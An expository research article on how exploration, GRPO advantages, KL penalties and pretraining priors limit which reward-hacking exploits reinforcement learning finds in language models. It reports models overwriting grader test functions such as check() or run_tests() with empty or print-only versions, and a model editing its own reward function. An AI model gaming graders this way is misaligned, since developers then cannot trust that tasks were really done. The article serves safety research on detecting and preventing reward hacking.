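# Exploration limits on which reward exploits reinforcement learning can discover

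## What does it mean for training to discover an exploit?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it in the later stages of training. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to score highly without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. But training cannot strengthen an exploit that the model never tries. Whether a flaw does any harm therefore depends partly on what the model does during training, which in turn depends on its earlier training and on how widely the process samples its behaviour.

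### From text predictor to policy

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, for example, it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reply by having it imitate sample answers.

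Reinforcement learning usually comes next, in two main forms. In one, a second model that has learned human preferences scores the output. In the other, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a reference or running code against tests.

The model in training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The *starting policy* is the model when reinforcement learning begins, and its *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to different behaviours. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. At each step, the training program samples a batch of rollouts, a grader scores each one, and an update shifts the policy towards the rollouts that scored better than the others. Lambert points out that classical reinforcement learning starts from a random policy, whereas a language model starts with strong tendencies. He describes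 training as taking behaviour that occasionally works in the base model and making it robust.

The grader's number is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for what the developer wants. A *loophole* is a flaw in the proxy reward or its surroundings that lets unwanted behaviour score well. An *exploit* is a behaviour that earns reward through a loophole without doing the task. *Exploration* means whatever determines which behaviours the policy tries: sampling randomness, the number of rollouts, the choice of prompts, and any reasoning the model writes before answering.

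### A loophole goes from unused to habitual

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list. The grader loads a function named `check()`, which holds twenty hidden tests, then runs the policy's code in the same session, then calls `check()`. The reward is 1 if no error appears and 0 otherwise. The developer has overlooked that in Python a later definition replaces an earlier one of the same name, so a rollout that defines its own `check()` overwrites the hidden tests.

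Suppose the starting policy solves the task in one attempt out of five and defines a function called `check()` in one attempt out of 50,000. With 256 rollouts per step, a rollout should define `check()` about once every 195 steps. So for a long while the loophole has no effect, and the reward curve looks just as it would with a sound grader.

Programmers often end a script with a few tests, and the policy has learned this habit from its pretraining text. In one rollout, it writes a faulty median function that doesn't sort the list, then adds some tests and happens to name them `check()`. The tests use lists that are already sorted, so the faulty function passes and the rollout earns a reward of 1. This can happen without the policy representing cheating, or even the existence of a grader.

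If most other attempts at the same prompt failed, this rollout's reward is above average, and the update makes everything in it a little more probable, including closing with a function called `check()`. Similar rollouts then appear more often. A `check()` with real tests sometimes fails, while an empty one never does, so later updates favor the empty version. A few dozen steps later, the policy may open every answer with an empty `check()` and attach any median function, correct or not. "Discovery" is shorthand for this whole process and implies no insight on the policy's part.

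The forum post *Steering RL Training* (2025) describes a very similar case in real training runs. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on medium and hard programming problems where its code could overwrite the grader's `run_tests()` function. The prompt named that function but did not say that the model could replace it. Before training, 0.09% of outputs exploited the loophole or attempted to, which works out to roughly one attempt every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. In every run, the exploit became more common than honest solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the trained models exploited the grader in about 79% of test cases, and in another 14% they solved the problem correctly but overwrote the function anyway. Some replacement functions returned immediately, others printed the test values without checking them, and others hardcoded a few answers and tested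 only those.

### What an exploit needs before it can take hold

For a policy to learn an exploit, the loophole has to exist, the policy has to sample the behaviour that uses it, and that behaviour has to earn more reward than the alternatives.

A list of a grader's flaws is a poor guide to which ones will matter, though most discussion of reward hacking is about finding and patching such flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, study language models that judge mathematical answers, some of which will mark a lone "{" as correct. They point to an earlier experiment in which one such judge failed probes of this kind at high rates but no policy exploited it, while a policy did exploit a more accurate judge built from it. Their explanation is that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it, and probing the judge tests only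 whether the judge rewards it.

Sampling attempts at an exploit is not enough for training to discover it either. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, allowed two small models (Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B) to rewrite the test function in a coding environment, but did not prompt them to do so. From the first training step, the models tried to rewrite it in a large share of rollouts. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real tests that their own solutions could not pass. Within about ten steps the rewriting faded and the models went back to trying to solve the problems. They seldom solved the medium and hard ones, and from around step 25 they returned to rewriting, this time successfully, by using print statements in place of tests. The pattern held across five random seeds for both models.

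When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to the exploit, while Llama, the weaker solver, still went back to it. They also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and the exploit took over sooner when the limit was tighter. The loophole was the same throughout, so the outcome depended on how much reward the models could earn by solving problems honestly.

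This experiment also shows that the distinction between sampling and reward depends on how finely one describes the behaviour. The models often rewrote the tests from the start and earned little for it, but rewrites that made the tests impossible to fail, which earned a lot, were evidently scarce in the first steps. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing output looks like, which then improved their rewrites. A few working rewrites may also have been present from the start and become more common once little else was earning reward. The published curves do not show which explanation is right. Either way, anyone who claims that a policy does or does not sample an exploit needs to specify which version of the exploit they mean.

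### Turner's essay and Christiano's reply

The idea that exploration limits what reward can do entered the alignment debate largely through Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argued that reward changes a system by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. He was arguing against a common expectation that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning would end up pursuing reward itself, and would seize the button that dispenses it if it could. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its bin-related behaviour, but if the robot has never pressed the button, there is no button-pressing for reward to strengthen.

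Turner gives the example of a hugely rewarding drug on the far side of the world. Some classical algorithms provably converge on the best possible policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good every state of the world is and passes each value back to neighbouring states until the values stop changing. The drug's value would spread back to wherever the agent is, and the agent would go to get the drug. Human learning never forces people to try the drug, and no realistic AI would try every action, since some actions would destroy it. So the proofs do not apply, and a reward source that the agent never samples does not change it.

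Turner later narrowed the essay's claims. The original version said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as not true in general, and said that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added that the argument addresses policy-gradient methods, the family used in the experiments above. He also conceded an exception: if an AI happens to press the button early in training, the update will make it press again. He advised keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effect of pressing it.

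Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments under the essay that training does not find optimal policies, but he doubted that exploration was the obstacle. He argued that a policy that works out which actions will score well, and takes them, will tend to outscore one that tries to do the task, so training should favour it over time. This requires no special exploration, because unless a developer designs the reward with extraordinary care, the highest-scoring action will sometimes differ from the intended one during ordinary work. Turner answered that his claim was mostly about exploration, along with the possibility that a capable agent would steer its own training. He imagined an agent with a history of reward for raspberries, and a maze containing a blueberry worth a hundred times as much. If the agent stays out of the maze, training never reinforces seeking blueberries.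 Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee that the blueberry would change what it seeks could also foresee the reward, and would go and get it.

Much of this disagreement is about how far an exploit is from what the policy ordinarily does. Christiano's point is convincing for flaws that ordinary work runs into, such as the one in the median grader, because a policy that writes tests will sooner or later give them the wrong name. Turner's is convincing for reward sources far from anything the policy does, such as a file on another machine where the scores are stored. Researchers have to measure how far away a particular loophole is, because it doesn't follow from either argument.

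After language models began gaming coding tests in large numbers, people asked Turner whether this had refuted him. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner (2025) replied that people use "reward hacking" both for finding an unintended way to satisfy the grader, such as hardcoding the answers to tests, and for trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. He said his essay had been about valuing reward, whereas people were almost entirely seeing models exploit graders. As evidence, he cited an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model in stages towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

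For exploration, though, a rate of 8 in 33,000 is less reassuring. It is about a quarter of the 0.09% from which Qwen3-4B's exploit grew. The comparison is loose, because the settings differ and a rare behaviour grows only if training rewards it, but 8 in 33,000 might still be frequent enough for a long run to pick up.

Turner also retracted his 2022 assumption that a system early in training would know nothing about reward and so could have no reward-seeking thoughts to reinforce. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so such thoughts may be present from the first step. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. Under the same post, one commenter thought that stumbling into the reward code of a production system would be really difficult, while another found it quite natural.

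Whether an exploit began as a mistake or as an attempt to get reward matters less than one might expect when it first appears, because an empty `check()` gets the same update either way. The difference could matter a lot later, since a policy that has learned to seek reward itself might try loopholes it was never rewarded for using.

### Three readings of "cannot discover"

People who say that training cannot discover an exploit may mean that discovery is impossible, improbable within the training budget, or slow.

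Few exploits are strictly impossible for a language model to discover, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives some probability, however small, to every string it could write. An exploit is impossible only when an outside limit rules it out, for example if the policy has no access to a tool it would need, or if the exploit is longer than the permitted output (1,536 tokens in the Qwen3-4B runs).

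If a fraction p of rollouts contain the exploit, the chance of seeing it at least once in N rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each has 51,200 rollouts. If the `check()` accident occurs in one in 50,000 rollouts, it has a 64% chance of happening at least once during the run. At one in ten million, the chance is about 0.5%. This calculation assumes that p stays constant, but p may change because training on the honest task can make self-written tests more or less common. *Reward hacking indicators*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, applies the same reasoning to safety, concluding that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the exploit is rare enough relative to the total number of completions. Such a small rate is difficult to estimate because many different strings can count as the same exploit.

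Slow learning is a separate case, in which the exploit appears and earns reward but becomes only slightly more common with each training step, perhaps because the grader accepts it only sometimes or because honest answers earn nearly as much. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variants of reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit "very slowly, if at all" unless a prompt told them to look for exploits. This leaves open whether they would have learned to exploit in a longer run.

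A flat curve at step 200 fits all three readings, but the rollouts can narrow them down. If a search through 51,200 rollouts finds dozens of rewarded exploits and no upward trend, the policy has already found the loophole, and weak reinforcement or higher-reward alternatives are keeping it from becoming more common. If the search finds none, the exploit may be out of reach or merely rare. Drawing more samples from the starting policy would take little compute and would begin to show which.

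## Why can training strengthen only what the model samples?

Policy-gradient training changes a model's weights in the direction that raises its average reward. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to an output y, and let r(y) be the reward the grader would give that output. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over every output the model could write. No computer can add this up, because even a one-page answer has far more possible versions than anyone could list. A standard identity gets round the problem. A small change in π(y) equals π(y) times the change in its logarithm, so the gradient of J (the direction in which J rises fastest) is

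∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

This is an average over outputs that the policy itself would produce, so training can estimate it by sampling N rollouts and scoring them:

estimate = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)

The advantage Aᵢ is how much better rollout i scored than its comparison group. Using the advantage instead of the raw reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing the direction it points on average.

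### A missing output adds no term

The gradient estimate has one term per rollout, so an exploit that appears in no rollout has no term, however well it would have scored. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the estimate from REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. "Correct" here means whatever the grader accepts, so if the policy otherwise always fails a prompt, the estimate for that prompt is zero unless a rollout contains an exploit.

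The exact gradient includes the missing exploit, weighted by its probability. For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, the weight in a batch of 256 rollouts is almost always zero. About once in 3,900 batches, the exploit appears and its weight is 1/256, about 3,900 times too large. Averaged over enough batches, the sampled weight approaches the exact one, but a training run may have only a few hundred batches.

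An exploit's probability can change even when the exploit is absent from the batch, because probabilities must sum to one. Take a simplified model in which every possible output has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the advantages in a batch sum to zero, the update leaves the logit of every unsampled output unchanged. The probabilities of all those outputs then rise or fall by the same factor, so the update doesn't favour an unsampled exploit that would earn full marks over unsampled gibberish.

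### The chance of a first sample

Each training run in the study by Lyu and colleagues had 300 steps of 256 rollouts, or 76,800 rollouts. By the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^N, an exploit with a probability of one in a million per rollout has about a 7% chance of appearing at least once in such a run. The chance rises to 54% for a probability of one in 100,000 and to over 99.9% for one in 10,000. On average, an exploit first appears after 1/p rollouts, and a developer would need about three times that many to be 95% sure of seeing it.

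The p in this calculation is an average over the training prompts, which makes exploits easier to find than honest skills in one respect. Huang and colleagues measure how well a starting policy covers the best answers by averaging 1/p across prompts, so a few prompts with very low p are enough to make coverage look poor. The chance of seeing an exploit for the first time depends most on the prompts where the exploit is most likely. Suppose a policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 attempts on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest. Its average rate is one in 100,000, which gives it the 54% chance above, even though the policy never produces the exploit on 99% of prompts.

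A policy that samples an exploit once may still never learn to use it regularly. In one control run, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy against an exploitable judge without first teaching it any of the known exploits. It produced 5 exploit-like responses in 76,800, and exploitation never became common. Whether an exploit becomes common after the first sample depends on how strongly each success is reinforced and how often successes occur.

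### How GRPO sets the size of the push

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in most of the experiments discussed here, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives the success about 2.47.) In general, if a share q of the group earns the reward, each success gets √((1 − q)/q) and each failure gets −√(q/(1 − q)).

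| Successes in a group of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, whether all passed or all failed, the group does not change the policy. A prompt that the policy always fails therefore has no effect on training until a response passes the grader. Training then reinforces that response as strongly as it can, even if the response is an exploit. Lyu and colleagues calculated that early in training, a rewarded response got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

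Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the margin from the advantage. If seven rollouts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the higher-scoring rollout still gets an advantage of 2.65. So a loophole that scores only slightly higher than honest work can get the full advantage, provided the honest attempts tie. A larger group increases a lone success's advantage but reduces its weight in the group's average. In a group of 64, the advantage is 7.9 and the weight is 0.12, compared with 2.65 and 0.33 in a group of eight.

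Many graders accept an exploit only some of the time. If a grader accepts it with probability f, and a share q of the rollouts in the group earn the reward, the exploit's average advantage is (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)). An exploit that works 30% of the time has a positive average advantage on prompts where 10% of rollouts succeed and a negative one on prompts where 60% do. Training on the easier prompts would make this exploit rarer, even though it sometimes earns the full reward there.

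### Why a rare exploit grows slowly at first

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that when a policy samples an output, the change in that output's logit is proportional to one minus its probability. For a rare exploit this factor is almost 1, so each rewarded sample gets nearly the largest possible push. But the pushes arrive only as often as the policy samples the exploit, which is in proportion to p. The exploit's percentage growth per step is therefore also proportional to p. In symbols, with c standing for the combined effect of batch size, learning rate and advantage:

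dp/dt ≈ c p², which gives 1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) − ct

1/p falls linearly with training steps, and the exploit's probability p rises sharply as 1/p nears zero, after roughly 1/(c p(0)) steps. An exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach this rise.

Suppose there are 256 rollouts per step and each rewarded sample makes the exploit 5% more likely, a figure chosen to match the pace of the Qwen3-4B runs described earlier. An exploit that starts at a rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes common after about 80 steps, and one that starts at 1 in 10,000 after about 800. In a 300-step run, the policy is almost certain to sample the rarer exploit, probably about ten times, but its rate rises only to about 1 in 6,000, a change too small for a developer to see on the reward curve. Half of the total wait goes into the first doubling, which is why exploits tend to look absent for most of a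 run and then spread quickly.

Bad luck in sampling explains only part of this slowness. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) studied a version of policy gradient that uses the payoff of every action in every round. They found that each logit still moves by the step size times the action's own probability times the amount by which its payoff beats the average. They compare this with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a percentage rate that depends on its payoff and not on how rare it is. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy that starts at one in a million takes about 1.5 times as long to spread as one that starts at one in 10,000, compared with 100 times as long under policy gradient.

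Hennes and colleagues show this slow start in a coin-matching game where the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. By the switch, policy gradient has made tails rare, so it is slow to bring tails back. A one-line change to the algorithm removes the extra factor that causes the delay. The slow start therefore comes from a choice in the algorithm's design, which GRPO shares but other ways of learning from reward need not.

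By the same arithmetic, a common exploit should gain a growing lead over a rarer one that earns equal reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a policy that is a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours. They prove that when two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the more common to the less common keeps increasing.

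### Beating the average may not be enough

An update raises an exploit's logit, on average, only if the exploit scores above the group's mean. Its probability also depends on how the logits of other behaviours change. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 5% and a reward of 1, honest solutions have a probability of 60% and a reward of 0.9, and failures have a probability of 35% and a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.59. The exploit exceeds this mean by more than the honest solutions do, but the honest solutions are twelve times as common, so their logit rises about nine times as fast. As a result, the exploit's probability falls even though it has the highest reward.

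Huang and colleagues call the extreme form of this *coverage collapse*. They construct a problem in which the starting policy produces the best response at least roughly one-sixth of the time. REINFORCE then makes that response exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises at every step. It needs exponentially many steps to bring the response back. This happens even with exact gradients, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not prevent it.

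Huang and colleagues present coverage collapse as a failure because they have good answers in mind. When the highest-reward response is an exploit, the same collapse protects the developer. Ordinary competent responses can displace a high-reward exploit before training has strengthened it, and the constructed case suggests that the exploit could stay suppressed for a very long time. They also show that the problem goes away if training regularly resets the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, to the latest policy. By the same reasoning, these resets should help rare, high-reward exploits persist.

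The 1/p rule simplifies by treating the exploit as a single output with its own logit, on one typical prompt, with small updates and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It also assumes that the gap between the exploit's reward and the average reward stays about the same, which is not true in the example above because honest solutions are still improving. Real runs break all of these assumptions to some degree. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a policy with a higher starting rate of exploitation sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its rollouts were exploits. The order of the prompts, the number of rollouts and the learning rate all affected how long this took. The rule is best read as describing what happens when only the starting probability changes.

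### An experiment that changes the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) came close to testing that claim directly. They used reinforcement learning to reward small models for producing the film quotation about life being like a box of chocolates. Before this training, they fine-tuned some copies of each model to make the quotation more likely and others to suppress it. They then estimated the quotation's probability from 10,000 samples, before and after reinforcement learning.

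All four suppressed models started and finished at 0.00%. The untouched Qwen3-8B also started at 0.00% and learned nothing, while a copy that fine-tuning had raised to 43% reached 100%. These are copies of the same model given the same reward, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning. The most obvious thing it changed was the starting probability.

The untouched models in between are more informative about timing. Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation in 3.5% of attempts, stayed near that rate for about 40 steps and then climbed to 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached 10%. Clay and colleagues count the smaller model as a failure and say it was statistically improbable that it would hit the quotation by chance. That explanation doesn't fit their figures well, because a model at 0.48% should produce the quotation about once in 200 attempts, and this one's rate rose twentyfold.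 Slow growth seems a better description. If the 1/p rule held exactly and the models were otherwise alike, a 40-step wait at 3.5% would correspond to nearly 300 steps at 0.48%. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Qwen3-1.7B might have reached a similar rate in a longer run.

### What coverage theory adds

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) partly answers whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the wait. It defines a *coverage coefficient* as the largest ratio, across all outputs, between the probability the best available policy gives an output and the probability the starting policy gives it. Informally, this is the number of responses one must draw from the starting policy before a high reward turns up by chance.

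They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw about that many samples, up to a ceiling set partly by the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. An algorithm can avoid this only by having the grader score a large fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a case in which only one response in a large space earns a high reward, and the learner doesn't know which. The learner can guess policy settings until one happens to favour that response, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of adjustable dimensions. Otherwise it has to keep sampling from the starting policy until the response appears.

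Algorithms that deliberately seek out novel responses can reduce the number of responses that need grading, even when coverage is poor, but the theorem shows that they cannot, in general, avoid the computation needed to generate responses. An expensive or slow grader therefore gives a developer less protection than it may seem to, because an algorithm can look through many candidates and send only the unusual ones to be scored.

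The proof does not depend on why the hidden response scores well, so it covers exploits as well as good answers. But the theorem is about worst cases. It shows that some problems have rewards this hard to find, and to rely on it for safety, a developer would need to know that a particular loophole is one of them. The hidden response in the proof is hard to find because only policies already close to the right one are likely to produce it, so training cannot approach it gradually, as it can with many real exploits. For example, a policy that has learned to end its answers with honest tests needs only a small change to end them with empty ones.

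### Weights that many behaviours share

The simplified model with a separate logit for every output leaves out the most important fact about neural networks, which is that all outputs depend on the same weights. When training takes a small step of size η, the log-probability of any other output y′, sampled or not, changes by approximately

(η/N) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(y′) · ∇log π(yᵢ)

The dot product measures how much a weight change that favours one output also favours the other. It is close to zero for unrelated outputs and can be large for similar ones. If training reinforces an empty `check()` in answers to a problem about medians, it probably also makes an empty `check()` more likely in answers to a sorting problem that hasn't yet appeared in training. Similarly, penalising one failed trick can make similar tricks less likely before the policy tries them.

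Barzdukas and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior that the model never samples during that training. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model played each character about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, and accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the model had learned to play Alice everywhere. It now refused every question labelled B, although it had seen none during reinforcement learning.

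This case is artificial because fine-tuning had already taught the model to refuse and had tied the refusals to a name, so reinforcement learning only had to select the name. It shows that reward can strengthen an existing behaviour in situations where the policy has not sampled it, but not that reward can create a new one. Strengthening an existing exploit in this way may be enough to cause trouble. Deng and colleagues likewise model exploitation on one programming problem as raising the probability of exploitation on others.

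The sampling limit applies to each update separately. Only behaviours sampled from the current policy can supply a reward signal at that step, and each update changes what the next batch is likely to contain. Suppose an exploit that involves self-written tests starts with a one-in-ten-million chance of appearing in each rollout. Its chance of appearing at least once in a 76,800-rollout run is under 1%. If honest training makes self-written tests a hundred times more common early in the run, and the exploit becomes more common by the same factor, that chance rises to about 50%, although the exploit has never earned any reward.

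### Exploits built from rewarded steps

Training can also find a long exploit one move at a time if each move earns some reward. For example, an exploit might take three moves, each with a one in 100 chance of following the one before. The whole sequence has a probability of one in a million, so if only the complete exploit earns reward, a run of 76,800 rollouts will probably miss it. If each move earns reward by itself, the policy will sample the first move hundreds of times and learn it. The second move then has a one in 100 chance in almost every rollout, and once the policy learns that move, so does the third. By the 1/p rule, the expected wait is about 100 rollouts for each move, instead of a million for the whole sequence.

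*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. When the grader scores only finished answers, the number of graded attempts needed is inversely proportional to the starting policy's probability of a correct answer. On prompts where that policy does no better than choosing tokens at random, the number can reach the order of k^N for an answer of N tokens with k choices for each. When the grader indicates after each token whether the answer is right so far, the number falls to the order of N times k. For twelve tokens with ten choices each, k^N is a trillion and N times k is 120. Few real graders give such complete feedback, and one that did so for an exploit would do so by accident, but some form of partial credit is common.

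Clay and colleagues tried partial credit on a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. The rate rose to 10.2% when they rewarded only correct final answers, and to 92.2% when a second model also gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results. With partial credit, some solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviours that the starting model almost never produces.

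Their results support the narrower conclusion that partial credit helps a model find only the steps it rewards, and that the model must still find the last step by chance. The model already solved the problem about one time in 25, far more often than most exploits occur before training. In a copy where fine-tuning had suppressed the correct answer to 0%, the same detailed reward raised the average score to about 0.6, so the model was relearning the intermediate steps, but it never produced the final answer. A coding grader that rewards each passed test is thus more likely to lead a policy to a complicated exploit than one that gives a reward only when every test passes, but only if the partly finished exploit already passes some tests.

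## Does pretraining shield language models from some exploits?

A reinforcement learning agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to travel in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, lists several cases of this sort. An agent that starts from random actions has no bias towards racing over circling. A language model has learned from text that people wrote, so it rarely produces anything that nobody would write. Reinforcement learning may therefore fail to discover some exploits because they are too strange for the model to try.

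### The argument at full strength

Degenerate or bizarre outputs are very rare in human text. For example, people don't answer a question about fractions with a hundred tokens of gibberish that a reward model happens to score highly, so a model that predicts people well must make such answers rare too. Training can strengthen only what the policy samples, so it will almost certainly never discover an answer with a probability of one in a billion. If such an answer does turn up, the KL penalty that many developers have added discourages the policy from learning it. This term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy, and most heavily for making very rare outputs common.

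Staying close to the starting policy also helps for a reason that has little to do with discovery. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want across the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive roughly as they do now. Similarly, a reward model that learned from ratings of the starting policy's outputs should be most accurate on outputs like those. They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and prove that the proxy reward, minus a suitable penalty for leaving the base policy, gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger.

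If all this is right, a developer can safely leave some flaws unpatched, including flaws that nobody has noticed. This protection would be useful enough to justify checking how much of it follows from the mathematics.

### What a KL penalty permits

With the penalty, training tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the proxy reward and β is the price of each unit of divergence. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own outputs, in units called nats. A policy that always produced an output with a starting probability of one in a million would pay ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Dropping a common output is cheap by comparison. A policy that stops writing something it used to write half the time pays only 0.7 nats.

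*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the best policy under this objective. Treat each π(y) as a free variable, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative for each π(y) to zero. What remains is ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, or

π*(y) = (1/Z) π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

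Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. A larger β weakens the evidence, so reward changes the starting policy's probabilities less. An exploit with a low prior needs strong evidence to become likely.

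The evidence can be very strong because it grows exponentially with reward. Suppose an exploit has a prior probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every other output earns 0.

| β | Factor by which reward multiplies the exploit's odds | Exploit's share of outputs at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

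Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns the exploit from an occasional behavior into nearly everything the policy does. The threshold is the reward gap divided by ln(1/prior), which is 0.072 here. A developer who doesn't know the exploit's prior, or that the exploit exists, can't tell whether a given β is above or below the threshold.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, met a similar difficulty when they tried to train an agent with a constant KL penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started to improve. They replaced the constant penalty with a hard cap on total divergence, built into the agent.

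The table also assumes that the policy never solves the task honestly. Suppose instead that it does so in 20% of attempts, for the same reward of 1. Reward then multiplies the probabilities of honest solutions and exploits by the same factor, so there are five exploits for every million honest solutions at any β above zero. The prior therefore keeps the exploit rare on prompts the policy can solve, and the table applies to prompts where the policy can only exploit or fail. This fits Wu and Tang's experiments, in which Phi-4-mini returned to its exploit only on the harder set of problems.

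An output with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. This would shield the model completely from exploits that need that output, but it happens only when something outside the policy makes the output impossible, such as a sampler that discards unlikely tokens.

Resetting the reference model weakens the penalty. If a developer trains to the optimum at β = 0.1, makes that policy the new reference, and trains to the optimum again, the reward multiplies the exploit's odds by 22,026 a second time. The exploit's probability rises from 2.2% to 99.8%, the same result as halving β.

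Some current training runs use no KL penalty, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models had one. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, however unlikely they were at the start. They stress that this is unrelated to exploration and would be true even if training sampled every possible sequence equally often.

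So the formula describes the policy that perfect optimisation would reach, but a real run may not reach it. At β = 0.05, the best policy exploits the grader 99.8% of the time, yet a run of 76,800 rollouts will probably never sample the exploit. In cases like this, the sampling limit protects the developer much more than the penalty does.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a stricter penalty, the chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself (and subtracts one), so it penalizes making a rare output common far more heavily. In the worked example, with a weight of 0.1, the exploit's probability would rise from one in a million to only about six in a million. The researchers also apply the penalty to the situations the policy reaches, not just its choice of actions, because a few unusual actions can lead to entirely new situations.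 They tested this kind of penalty in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and training from human feedback, and true reward improved in all four. They found the usual penalty on actions difficult to tune in some of these environments.

### A guarantee that training does not provide

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed an idealised agent called a quantilizer, which gives a cleaner version of the shield. It takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by proxy reward, and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of that distribution, as ranked by the proxy.

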